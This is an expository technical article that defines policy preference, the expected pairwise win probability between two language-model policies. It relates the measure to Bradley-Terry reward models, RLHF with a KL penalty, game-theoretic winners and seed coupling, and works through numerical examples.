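# Policy preference: comparing two language model policies by expected pairwise preference

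## Language models as policies and preferences between two responses

Policy preference is a way of comparing two language models. Each model writes one response to the same randomly drawn prompt, and a judge decides which response is better. A model wins the comparison if, over many such draws, the judge picks its response more than half the time, with a tie counting as half. Developers already use estimates of how often a model's response is picked, which they call win rates. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes win rates from human raters or judge models as a way to evaluate a model that has learned from human preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantity as the training objective.

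### A language model is a stochastic policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step until it draws the marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, Zeng and colleagues write it as

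π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

If a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model produces it 36% of the time.

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A policy maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns a heater on or off depending on the room temperature. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the complete response, so a policy here is a rule that gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The prompt may be a single question or, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) allow in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the whole history of a conversation.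 Any change to the response probabilities makes a different policy, so the same trained network with a different sampling setting counts as a second policy.

"Stochastic" means that the same prompt can produce different responses, even when there is little room for variety. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports repeated runs of seven systems on standard benchmarks. Two runs agreed 96.9% of the time through the programming interface and 94.8% of the time through the chat interface. On WinoGrande, a benchmark with only two possible answers per question, GPT 5.4 Thinking's answers differed between runs about 18 more times per hundred in the chat interface than through the programming interface. Longer responses vary much more in their wording.

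A policy specifies how a model responds to a given prompt, while the prompt distribution, ρ, gives the probability of drawing each prompt when someone trains or compares policies. In practice, ρ is usually a dataset from which prompts are sampled. The source of the prompts matters a good deal. For example, programmers' questions and schoolchildren's questions form two different prompt distributions, and a model that does well on the first may do badly on the second.

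### What it means to prefer one response

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models' responses. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

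That is one judgment by one person. The response preference, P(y ≻ y' | x), is the probability that such a judgment favors y over y' on prompt x. This probability can be interpreted in two ways.

On the population reading, the response preference for y over y' is the share of people who prefer y. Munos et al. and Halpern et al. both define it as the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers y to y'. People differ in which response they prefer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, with more agreement about law than about the arts. If opinion were split in the same proportion on every pair, agreement of 71.4% would correspond to a response preference of about 0.83 for the more popular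 report.

On the single-judge reading, it is the probability that one particular judge picks y, which can also be far from both 0 and 1. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. A judge who picks y with probability 0.8, independently each time, would also repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked as strong and 58.6% of those they had marked as slight.

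Such a probability may not reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A. But they argue that the same variation can also come from people who answer without having an opinion, or from features that should not matter, such as the order of presentation. For example, a judge who always picks the first response will produce a preference of 0.5 when the order is random, and so will a judge who finds the two responses equally good.

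*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) combines the two readings by giving each annotator a personal probability of choosing a response and then averaging over randomly drawn annotators. The average doesn't show whether people disagree with one another or each person's choice varies. If 70% of people always prefer y and 30% always prefer y', the response preference is 0.7. It is also 0.7 if everyone picks y seven times in ten, but only in the first case is there a minority that would always have preferred y' when the model answers with y.

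### The complement rule and ties

Munos and colleagues assume that

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x).

If y has a 70% chance of being preferred to y', then y' has a 30% chance of being preferred to y. Any response therefore has a preference of one half against itself.

The complement rule fails when a judge declares a tie, because the judge has chosen neither response. Ties are common. Of the 821 judgments that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retains, 148 were ties. The usual remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each response. Cohere's report on its model *Command A* (2025) computes win rates this way, as wins plus half the ties, divided by all comparisons. Halpern and colleagues use the same convention for response preference. This convention restores the complement rule, since the two halves sum to one, and it applies from here on.

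Ties can also be discarded or modeled explicitly, instead of being counted as half a win for each side. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards them because this gives the best case for detecting a difference between two models. Discarding ties never changes which side is ahead, but it can greatly inflate the lead. With 10 wins, 5 losses and 85 ties, counting ties as half-wins gives 0.525, while discarding them gives 0.667. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls the half-point rule a common heuristic and describes Davidson's model, which has an extra parameter for how often ties occur, as more natural.

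### Scores and the Bradley-Terry model

Nobody can collect judgments on every possible pair of responses. To get from a finite set of comparisons to pairs that no one has judged, some assumption is necessary, and the most common is the Bradley-Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo first set it out in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. It supposes that each response has a score r(x, y), and that response preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

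P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The logistic function σ turns any difference between scores into a number between 0 and 1. If two responses have scores of log 9 and 0, using natural logarithms, the difference is log 9 and the preference for the first response is 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9. Equivalently, the responses have strengths of 9 and 1, and the stronger one wins 9 times out of 10. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the preference, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

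One justification for the formula comes from choice theory. Zeng and colleagues describe a judge who perceives each response's score plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and drawn from the same Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the judge's choice probabilities match the logistic formula exactly.

Hamilton and colleagues show that the assumption is equivalent to requiring that odds multiply. If y beats y' at odds of 9 to 1, and y' beats y'' at 2 to 1, then y must beat y'' at 18 to 1, a preference of about 0.95. Under this model, preferences cannot form a cycle in which people prefer y to y', y' to y'' and y'' to y. But Munos and colleagues note that a population's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent.

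### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The Bradley-Terry model is at the heart of the standard way to train language models on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the motive: it is very hard to write down by hand a reward that captures what people want, and easier to learn one from their reactions. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions and collect comparisons between pairs of its responses. They then fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score for a prompt and response, so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). At a difference of log 9 this is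 about 0.11 if the person agreed with the reward model and 2.30 if not. Finally they adjust the policy to maximize the average score minus a penalty for leaving the starting model, or reference policy, μ:

maximize over π: average over x from ρ of [ average of r(x, y) over y from π − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) ].

Lambert describes RLHF as now one stage among several, alongside imitation of good examples and training on problems whose answers a program can check.

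The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes, and unchecked optimization moves the policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ μ) = sum over y of π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ).

KL(π ‖ μ) is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy π, of the log of the ratio between the probability π gives a response and the probability the reference policy μ gives it. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when π often gives responses that μ almost never gives. For example, if μ chooses between two responses with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and π with 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(π ‖ μ) is about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though practitioners often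 call it one.

The number τ controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference policy. Halpern and colleagues give the exact solution for the ideal case where training can reach any policy. The best policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/τ) and rescaled to add up to 1. With scores of log 9 and 0, a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, and τ = 1, the best policy gives the better response 90% of the time. At τ = 0.5, it gives that response about 99% of the time, although people's preference for it is still 90%.

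### Constant-sum games and mixed strategies

Game theory offers an alternative to scores for organizing preferences. In a two-player constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if the other loses the same amount. Rock-paper-scissors is such a game if a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw one half, because the payoffs always total 1. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, and no assignment of scores to the three moves can reproduce this cycle.

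In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. The player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities. If a win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, playing each move a third of the time earns an average of 0.5 against any opponent. Uneven mixtures are weaker because an opponent can exploit them. For example, if someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper averages 0.625.

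Preferences between two responses define a constant-sum game. Two players each submit a response to the same prompt x. The player who submits y receives a payoff of P(y ≻ y' | x), and the player who submits y' receives P(y' ≻ y | x). By the complement rule, the payoffs sum to 1. A stochastic policy gives a mixed strategy for every prompt. Munos and colleagues define a game in which each player chooses a whole policy, and they look for a policy that no other policy beats.

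A response preference compares two fixed responses to one fixed prompt, but a model in use receives many prompts and may answer the same prompt differently each time. One model's responses may win on some prompts and lose on others, and the result on a single prompt may change with the responses sampled. We therefore need to define what it means for one policy to beat another, given preferences between individual responses.

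## How preference between two policies is defined

Munos and colleagues get from responses to policies by averaging. They start with a single response and an opponent policy, π', whose answer to the prompt x is random. The preference for the response y over the policy π' is the average preference for y over the responses that π' might give:

P(y ≻ π' | x) = sum over y' of π'(y' | x) · P(y ≻ y' | x).

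Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a and b, people prefer a to b with probability 0.8, and the opponent writes each response half the time. A comparison between identical responses counts as 0.5. Response a is compared with itself half the time and with b the other half, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Response b scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35.

The policy π also chooses its response at random. Its preference over π' on this prompt is therefore the average of those scores, weighted by how often π gives each response:

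P(π ≻ π' | x) = sum over y of π(y | x) · P(y ≻ π' | x).

Finally, Munos and colleagues average over prompts, using the prompt distribution ρ:

P(π ≻ π') = sum over x of ρ(x) · P(π ≻ π' | x).

This last quantity is the policy preference, P(π ≻ π'). It is also the probability that a judge picks the response from π in the following experiment. Both policies receive the same prompt, drawn from ρ, and each independently writes one response. One judge, drawn at random if the response preferences describe a population, sees both responses and picks the better one. If the judge declares a tie, a coin toss can settle it, and Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that giving each side half a point has the same expected result. A win rate from a finite number of runs has a sampling error, but P(π ≻ π') itself has none.

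### An example with two prompts

Let ρ contain two prompts. Prompt 1 comes up 70% of the time and is the one above, with P(a ≻ b) = 0.8. The policy π answers a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, and π' answers each with probability 0.5. Responses a and b score 0.65 and 0.35 against π', so

P(π ≻ π' | prompt 1) = 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.53.

Prompt 2 comes up 30% of the time. Its possible responses are c and d, with P(c ≻ d) = 0.9. Here π answers c only 20% of the time, and π' does so 70% of the time. Response c scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62 against π', and d scores 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. So

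P(π ≻ π' | prompt 2) = 0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.30.

Overall, P(π ≻ π') = 0.7 × 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.461. This is below one half, so π' is the preferred policy, even though π does better on the more common prompt.

When a prompt has only two possible responses, there is a shortcut that makes the reason easier to see. If π gives the more popular response with probability p, π' gives it with probability p', and people prefer it with probability q, then

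P(π ≻ π' | x) = 1/2 + (p − p') × (q − 1/2).

On prompt 1 this is 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.53, and on prompt 2 it is 1/2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. A policy gains a large lead on a prompt only if the two policies behave differently there and people care about the difference. The policies behave almost alike on prompt 1, so π gains only 0.03 there, but it loses 0.20 on prompt 2. With these response probabilities, π would be preferred overall only if prompt 1 made up more than about 87% of the draws.

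### Why the two responses must be independent

Software that samples from a language model uses random numbers determined by a "seed". If two models run with the same seed, they use the same random numbers, so their responses are not sampled independently. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of doing this deliberately when evaluating models. Sharing a seed doesn't change how likely each model is to give any particular response, but it does change how often particular pairs of responses are compared.

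Suppose a prompt has one good response and one bad one, and a judge always prefers the good one. One model gives the good response 70% of the time and the other 50%. If the models sample independently, the stronger model wins with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, the weaker one wins with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and otherwise they tie. If they sample with the same random seed, the weaker model never wins, which Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove for a class of samplers that includes PyTorch's default. The stronger model then wins 20% of the time, and they tie the other 80%.

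Either way, its lead is 0.20, and its score is 0.6 if ties count as half. But Corvelo Benz and colleagues count only outright wins, and with three models the ranking can then depend on whether the models share a seed. They construct an example with two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response with probability 0.4 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. These probabilities are 0.48 and 0.9 for model 2, and 0.5 and 0.89 for model 3. By average outright wins, model 3 comes first with independent draws and model 1 comes first with a shared seed. Counting ties as half puts model 1 first in both cases in this example.

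The half-point rule doesn't always help, though. Suppose the responses are rock, paper and scissors. One policy plays rock or scissors with equal probability, and its opponent plays scissors or paper with equal probability. If they draw independently, the first policy wins half the time, ties a quarter of the time and loses a quarter of the time, so it scores 0.625. Now suppose both use the PyTorch method, which here amounts to drawing one random number for each move and playing the available move with the highest number. If they share the numbers, wins, ties and losses each have probability one third, and the score falls to 0.5 even though neither policy has changed.

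Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that sharing seeds changed the ranking of real models. They compared six Llama models on 500 questions people had asked chatbots, with GPT-4o as the judge. With independent draws, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it were statistically indistinguishable in first place. With shared seeds, the original alone ranked first. Ties were more common with shared seeds and again scored zero, which probably explains some of this difference. Policy preference avoids the ambiguity by specifying independent draws.

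### The two directions sum to one

The complement rule for responses carries over to policies. Averaging it over prompts and pairs of responses gives

P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π) = 1.

In the two-prompt example π' therefore scores 0.539 against π, and there is no need to repeat the calculation.

A policy scores exactly one half against itself, since P(π ≻ π) and 1 − P(π ≻ π) must be equal. This holds even when its responses vary. On prompt 1, two independent draws from π differ 48% of the time, and when they do, the judge usually prefers one, but the preferred response is equally likely to be either draw.

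Both properties appear in a table that Munos and colleagues report for fourteen models trained to summarize text, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Every model scores 0.500 against itself. A model trained with one version of their method scores 0.598 against a model trained by RLHF, and the RLHF model scores 0.402 against it.

### Linearity in each policy

For a single prompt, the response preferences form a square table with one row and one column for each response. For prompt 1 the table is:

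| | Opponent answers a | Opponent answers b |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy answers a** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Policy answers b** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) represents such a table as a matrix P and each policy as a list of response probabilities. The preference for π over π' on this prompt is then πᵀPπ', a row vector times a matrix times a column vector. Multiplying P by π' = (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.65 and 0.35, the scores of the two responses against π'. Weighting these scores by π = (0.6, 0.4) and adding them gives 0.53, as before. The complement rule becomes the condition that P + Pᵀ is a matrix of ones, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged.

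The product is linear in each policy separately. If π' is fixed, moving one percentage point of π's probability from response b to response a adds 0.01 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.003 to the product, whether the initial probability of a was 10% or 90%. The size of this increase depends on π'.

Decision theorists use functions of the same form to describe preferences between lotteries. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) defines a skew-symmetric bilinear utility function as one that takes two lotteries, is linear in each, and changes sign when they swap places. Subtracting one half from policy preference on one prompt gives such a function. Its values for pairs of outcomes that are certain determine its values for all pairs of lotteries (*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, 2026). So two populations with the same response preferences must rank every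 pair of policies the same way, even if different combinations of individual opinions produce those preferences.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) require that an evaluation of a model from preference data be linear in the model, its opponent and the prompt distribution. They argue that an evaluation that isn't linear in the model would weight responses by something other than how often the model gives them.

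### What happens when policies are mixed

Suppose a developer has two policies, π₁ and π₂, and builds a third by tossing a coin for each prompt. With probability λ the response comes from π₁, and otherwise it comes from π₂. The mixed policy gives each response with probability λπ₁(y | x) + (1 − λ)π₂(y | x). By linearity, its score against any opponent π' is

λ · P(π₁ ≻ π') + (1 − λ) · P(π₂ ≻ π').

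For instance, an equal mixture of π and π' from the two-prompt example scores 0.5 × 0.461 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4805 against π'.

Against a fixed opponent, a mixture of policies can never do better than the best policy in it. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy always does at least as well. Therefore, if no deterministic policy beats a given policy, no policy does. Against π', the best choice is to answer a and c every time, which scores 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.641.

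Mixing can still help against an opponent who is free to choose. Always playing rock scores 0 against paper, and always playing paper scores 0 against scissors. An equal mixture of rock and paper scores 0.75 against rock, 0.25 against paper and 0.5 against scissors. Because scores are linear in the opponent's mixture, it scores at least 0.25 against any mixture of the three moves. The mixture has a better worst case because rock and paper lose to different moves.

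In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use the same averaging to replace a probability distribution over many policies with a single policy. This assumes that the policy class contains all such averages. The assumption is restrictive for neural networks of a fixed size, because averaging two networks' parameters generally doesn't average their response probabilities.

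The mixing must also apply to whole responses, so an equal mixture tosses one coin before the first word and uses the chosen policy throughout. Suppose π₁ always writes "red wine" and π₂ always writes "green tea", and that after any first word π₁ would continue with "wine" and π₂ with "tea". An equal mixture writes each phrase half the time. Averaging the two policies' probabilities at every word instead produces "red wine", "red tea", "green wine" and "green tea" a quarter of the time each. The results differ because the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, as Zeng and colleagues write it, and an average of products is not the product of the averages.

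Some training methods, such as that of Munos and colleagues, use a geometric mixture, to which the linear rule doesn't apply. This mixture multiplies powers of the two policies' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policies assign probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) to two responses, the geometric mixture with equal weights is (0.75, 0.25), while the ordinary mixture is (0.7, 0.3). If people prefer the first response to the second with probability 0.9, the geometric mixture scores 0.60 against the second policy and the ordinary mixture scores 0.58.

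### The meta-duel matrix

The idea of comparing policies this way predates its use for language models. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) considers applications such as web search, where a search engine can offer several rankings of documents for a query. The user's behavior indicates which of two rankings was better, but not how good either one was. In the paper, a duel is a comparison of two actions, with outcome +1 if the first action wins and −1 if the second wins. P(a, b) is the expected outcome of a duel between a and b.

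In their paper a policy is a deterministic rule that picks one action for each context, the counterpart of a prompt. A "meta-duel" between two policies π and π' draws a context at random and holds an ordinary duel between the two actions that the policies choose there. Its expected outcome is

M(π, π') = average over contexts x of P(π(x), π'(x)).

The matrix M has a row and a column for every policy. In the two-prompt example there are four deterministic policies, one for each way of choosing a or b on prompt 1 and c or d on prompt 2. The matrix below gives the expected outcome for the policy in the row against the policy in the column:

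| | a, c | a, d | b, c | b, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a, c** | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| **a, d** | −0.24 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| **b, c** | −0.42 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.24 |
| **b, d** | −0.66 | −0.42 | −0.24 | 0 |

The matrix quickly becomes too large to handle. A hundred prompts with two possible responses each allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, deterministic policies, so Dudík and colleagues look for algorithms that never write the matrix out. They randomize by drawing a policy from a probability distribution over the rows, and they define a von Neumann winner as a randomized policy of this kind that beats or ties every other.

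Such a distribution contains more detail than the comparison needs. Choosing "a, c" or "b, d" with equal probability gives the same response probabilities on each prompt as choosing "a, d" or "b, c" with equal probability. Because each meta-duel uses only one prompt, the two mixtures have the same score against every opponent. The stochastic policy of Munos and colleagues keeps only the response probabilities for each prompt.

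To convert from the probability of winning to the scale of Dudík and colleagues, double it and subtract 1: M(π, π') = 2P(π ≻ π') − 1. To go back, add 1 and halve. The result is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a tie contributes nothing. Swamy and colleagues use this scale too, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues use a third one that subtracts one half without doubling. The comparison of π with π' in the two-prompt example looks like this on each:

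| Scale | Range | Even match | π against π' |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(π ≻ π') | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.461 |
| 2P(π ≻ π') − 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | −0.078 |
| P(π ≻ π') − 1/2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.039 |

All three scales rank policies in the same order against a given opponent, but a reported lead of 0.04 means a win probability of 0.52 on the second scale and 0.54 on the third.

### When one policy counts as preferred

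Papers also differ on whether an even match counts as a preference. Munos and colleagues say that π is preferred over π' if P(π ≻ π') is at least 1/2. Halpern and colleagues require more than 1/2. Dudík and colleagues say that one action "beats" another if the probability that it is preferred is above 1/2, and "ties" it if the probability is exactly 1/2.

The weaker convention has a precedent in voting theory. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) considers a voter who ranks the possible outcomes and compares two lotteries over them. The voter prefers lottery p to lottery q if p is at least as likely as q to give the better outcome. This condition is the same as P(π ≻ π' | x) ≥ 1/2 if the judge has a fixed ranking of responses and ties count as half. One interpretation is that the voter picks the lottery less likely to cause regret once both outcomes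 are known.

Under the "at least" convention of Munos and colleagues, every policy is preferred over itself, and two evenly matched policies are each preferred over the other. The choice of convention matters most when looking for a policy that is preferred over all others. The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors ties every opponent, so it is preferred over every other policy under the "at least" convention and over none under the strict one. From here on, a policy is "preferred" over its opponent if it scores more than one half, and ties its opponent if it scores exactly one half.

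## Why the preference is averaged, and how this differs from average reward

A developer could compare two policies by averaging the response preference, comparing each policy's most likely response, counting the prompts on which each policy is preferred, or averaging a reward. These methods can disagree. In the two-prompt example, π is preferred on the prompt that makes up 70% of the draws, but averaging the response preference favors π'. Zhang and Ranganath base their argument for averaging preferences on two premises about how an evaluation should use preference data.

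### The argument for averaging

Their preference premise concerns the case with no randomness, where there is one prompt x, the policy always answers y, and its opponent always answers y'. The evaluation should then depend only on the response preference P(y ≻ y' | x) and increase with it.

Prompts and responses are random, so by the frequency premise the evaluation should weight each prompt, each response and each of the opponent's responses by how often it occurs. The evaluation is then linear in the prompt distribution and in each policy, as policy preference is.

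Only one family of evaluations satisfies both premises. Because the evaluation is linear in the prompt distribution, its value over many prompts is the average of its values on single prompts. Because it is linear in each policy, its value on a single prompt is the average of its values for pairs of fixed responses. By the preference premise, the value for a pair of fixed responses is some increasing function h of the response preference. So the evaluation must be

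V(π, π') = sum over x, y and y' of ρ(x) · π(y | x) · π'(y' | x) · h(P(y ≻ y' | x)).

If h leaves its input unchanged, V is policy preference.

The other two comparisons of responses violate the frequency premise. Comparing only the most likely responses treats a policy that gives response *a* 60% of the time as if it always gave *a*. Counting the prompts won also ignores some differences in frequency. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the opponent gives each half the time. Raising a policy's probability of the more popular response from 49% to 51% turns a lost prompt into a won one, but raising it from 51% to 100% doesn't change the count.

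### Objections to the premises

The preference premise treats equal response preferences equally, whatever the prompt. If 80% of people prefer one pasta recipe to another, and 80% prefer one answer about a drug dose to another, both pairs get the same value. But a mistake about the dose matters more. A developer can account for this in ρ by drawing medical prompts more often than users send them, since weighting a prompt more heavily has the same effect as drawing it more often.

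But no choice of ρ can give extra weight to a particular kind of response, which makes linearity in the policy the most doubtful requirement. Suppose a policy gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise gives an answer that people prefer to the opponent's with probability 0.51. Even if the dangerous answer always loses, the policy scores 0.999 × 0.51 ≈ 0.509, so it is still preferred. Linearity also means that going from no dangerous answers to one in a thousand lowers the score by exactly as much as going from 500 in a thousand to 501. A hospital might reasonably regard the first change as far more serious, because it can no longer rely on the model without checking.

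Linearity also means that a policy gets no credit for variety. Someone who asks for a bedtime story every night may want a different one each time. But if people like ten stories equally well, a policy that always tells the same one has the same value as a policy that varies among all ten.

Zhang and Ranganath reply that a non-linear evaluation weights responses by something other than their frequency. This is correct, but someone worried about dangerous answers wants an evaluation that does this. They can reject linearity, in which case the theorem no longer applies, or they can keep policy preference as the measure of quality and set a separate limit on dangerous answers. RLHF already combines a linear term with a non-linear one in a similar way, since average reward is linear in the policy and the KL penalty is not.

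### The choice of h

The premises allow any increasing h, but h is unsuitable for comparing two players unless their payoffs add up to a constant, which requires h(p) + h(1 − p) to be the same for every p. Squaring the response preference violates this condition. For example, if P(a ≻ b) = 0.8, a policy that tosses a coin between a and b gets 0.295 against itself, while a policy that always answers a gets 0.25 against itself.

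Two functions that meet this condition are the identity, h(p) = p, and the log-odds, h(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds function undoes the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. If that model holds, h(P(y ≻ y' | x)) is simply r(x, y) − r(x, y'), and averaging gives

V(π, π') = average reward of π − average reward of π'.

The opponent's average reward is a constant, so changing the opponent doesn't change which policy has the highest value. Average reward therefore ranks all policies in a single order, without cycles. With the identity, a policy can beat one opponent and lose to another.

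Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use the same idea to describe training. They write the function as Ψ and require only that it never decreases. The opponent π' is the fixed policy that wrote the responses in the preference data, and the objective is to

maximize over π: average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y' | x)) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ),

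where x comes from ρ, y from π and y' from π'. They prove that if Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimal policy as RLHF. If Ψ is the identity, the objective is P(π ≻ π') minus the penalty.

The two functions differ most when people nearly all agree:

| Response preference | Identity, minus one half | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
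| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.499 | 6.91 |

On the log-odds scale, going from 0.99 to 0.9933 counts as much as going from 0.5 to 0.6. Whether it should depends on why people agree. If 999 people in 1,000 prefer one answer, the other may be terrible, or it may be the same answer with a spelling mistake that everyone notices but that hardly matters. Response preference can't distinguish the two cases. The log-odds function assigns both a very large difference in quality, while the identity puts neither more than 0.5 above a tie.

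The identity also makes policy preference easier to estimate. A single judgment is either 1 or 0, and its average is the response preference, so a developer can estimate policy preference with one judgment for each pair of responses. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) relies on this when it studies a policy that samples N responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. Estimating how often this policy beats another doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model if the data cover the relevant pairs of responses. But the log-odds of a single judgment is infinite, and even three judgments per pair are often too few. If the true preference is 0.8, all three will favor the same response at least 51% of the time, and the estimated log-odds will still be infinite. Estimating the average log-odds therefore takes many judgments on each pair, or a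 model such as Bradley-Terry to connect the pairs.

### Near-certain preferences weaken the penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that infinite log-odds also cause a problem in training. If people always prefer y to y', the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then never produces y', however large the penalty τ is.

To see how the identity avoids this, take a prompt with two responses, and let the reference policy and the opponent each give both responses half the time. The table shows how often the best policy gives the more popular response under each objective:

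| Response preference | Log-odds, τ = 1 | Log-odds, τ = 10 | Identity, τ = 1 | Identity, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

The payoffs are on different scales, so the same τ is a stronger penalty under the identity, and the levels in the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. The important difference is in the last row, where a preference of 1 overrides the penalty completely under the log-odds but has almost the same effect as a preference of 0.99 under the identity.

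True preferences of exactly 1 are probably rare, but estimates of 1 are common, and with one judgment per pair every estimate is 0 or 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF works despite such estimates because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and smaller than the data would justify. This accidental error keeps the policy near the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, lacks that protection.

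### Higher average reward but fewer wins

Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and all rewards are known, a policy can have a higher average reward than an opponent and still lose to it. Munos and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose rewards are 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

- P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 9/10,
- P(y₃ ≻ y₁) = 2/3,
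- P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/11.

Suppose the developer may only use policies that give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. All of these are mixtures of two policies. Policy A gives y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third of the time, and policy B always gives y₃. Their average rewards are

A: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × log 9 = 0.732, and B: log 2 = 0.693.

A has the higher average reward, and because average reward is linear, no mixture of A and B does better. But

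P(B ≻ A) = 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99 ≈ 0.505.

So B is preferred to A, and by linearity it also beats every mixture that includes A.

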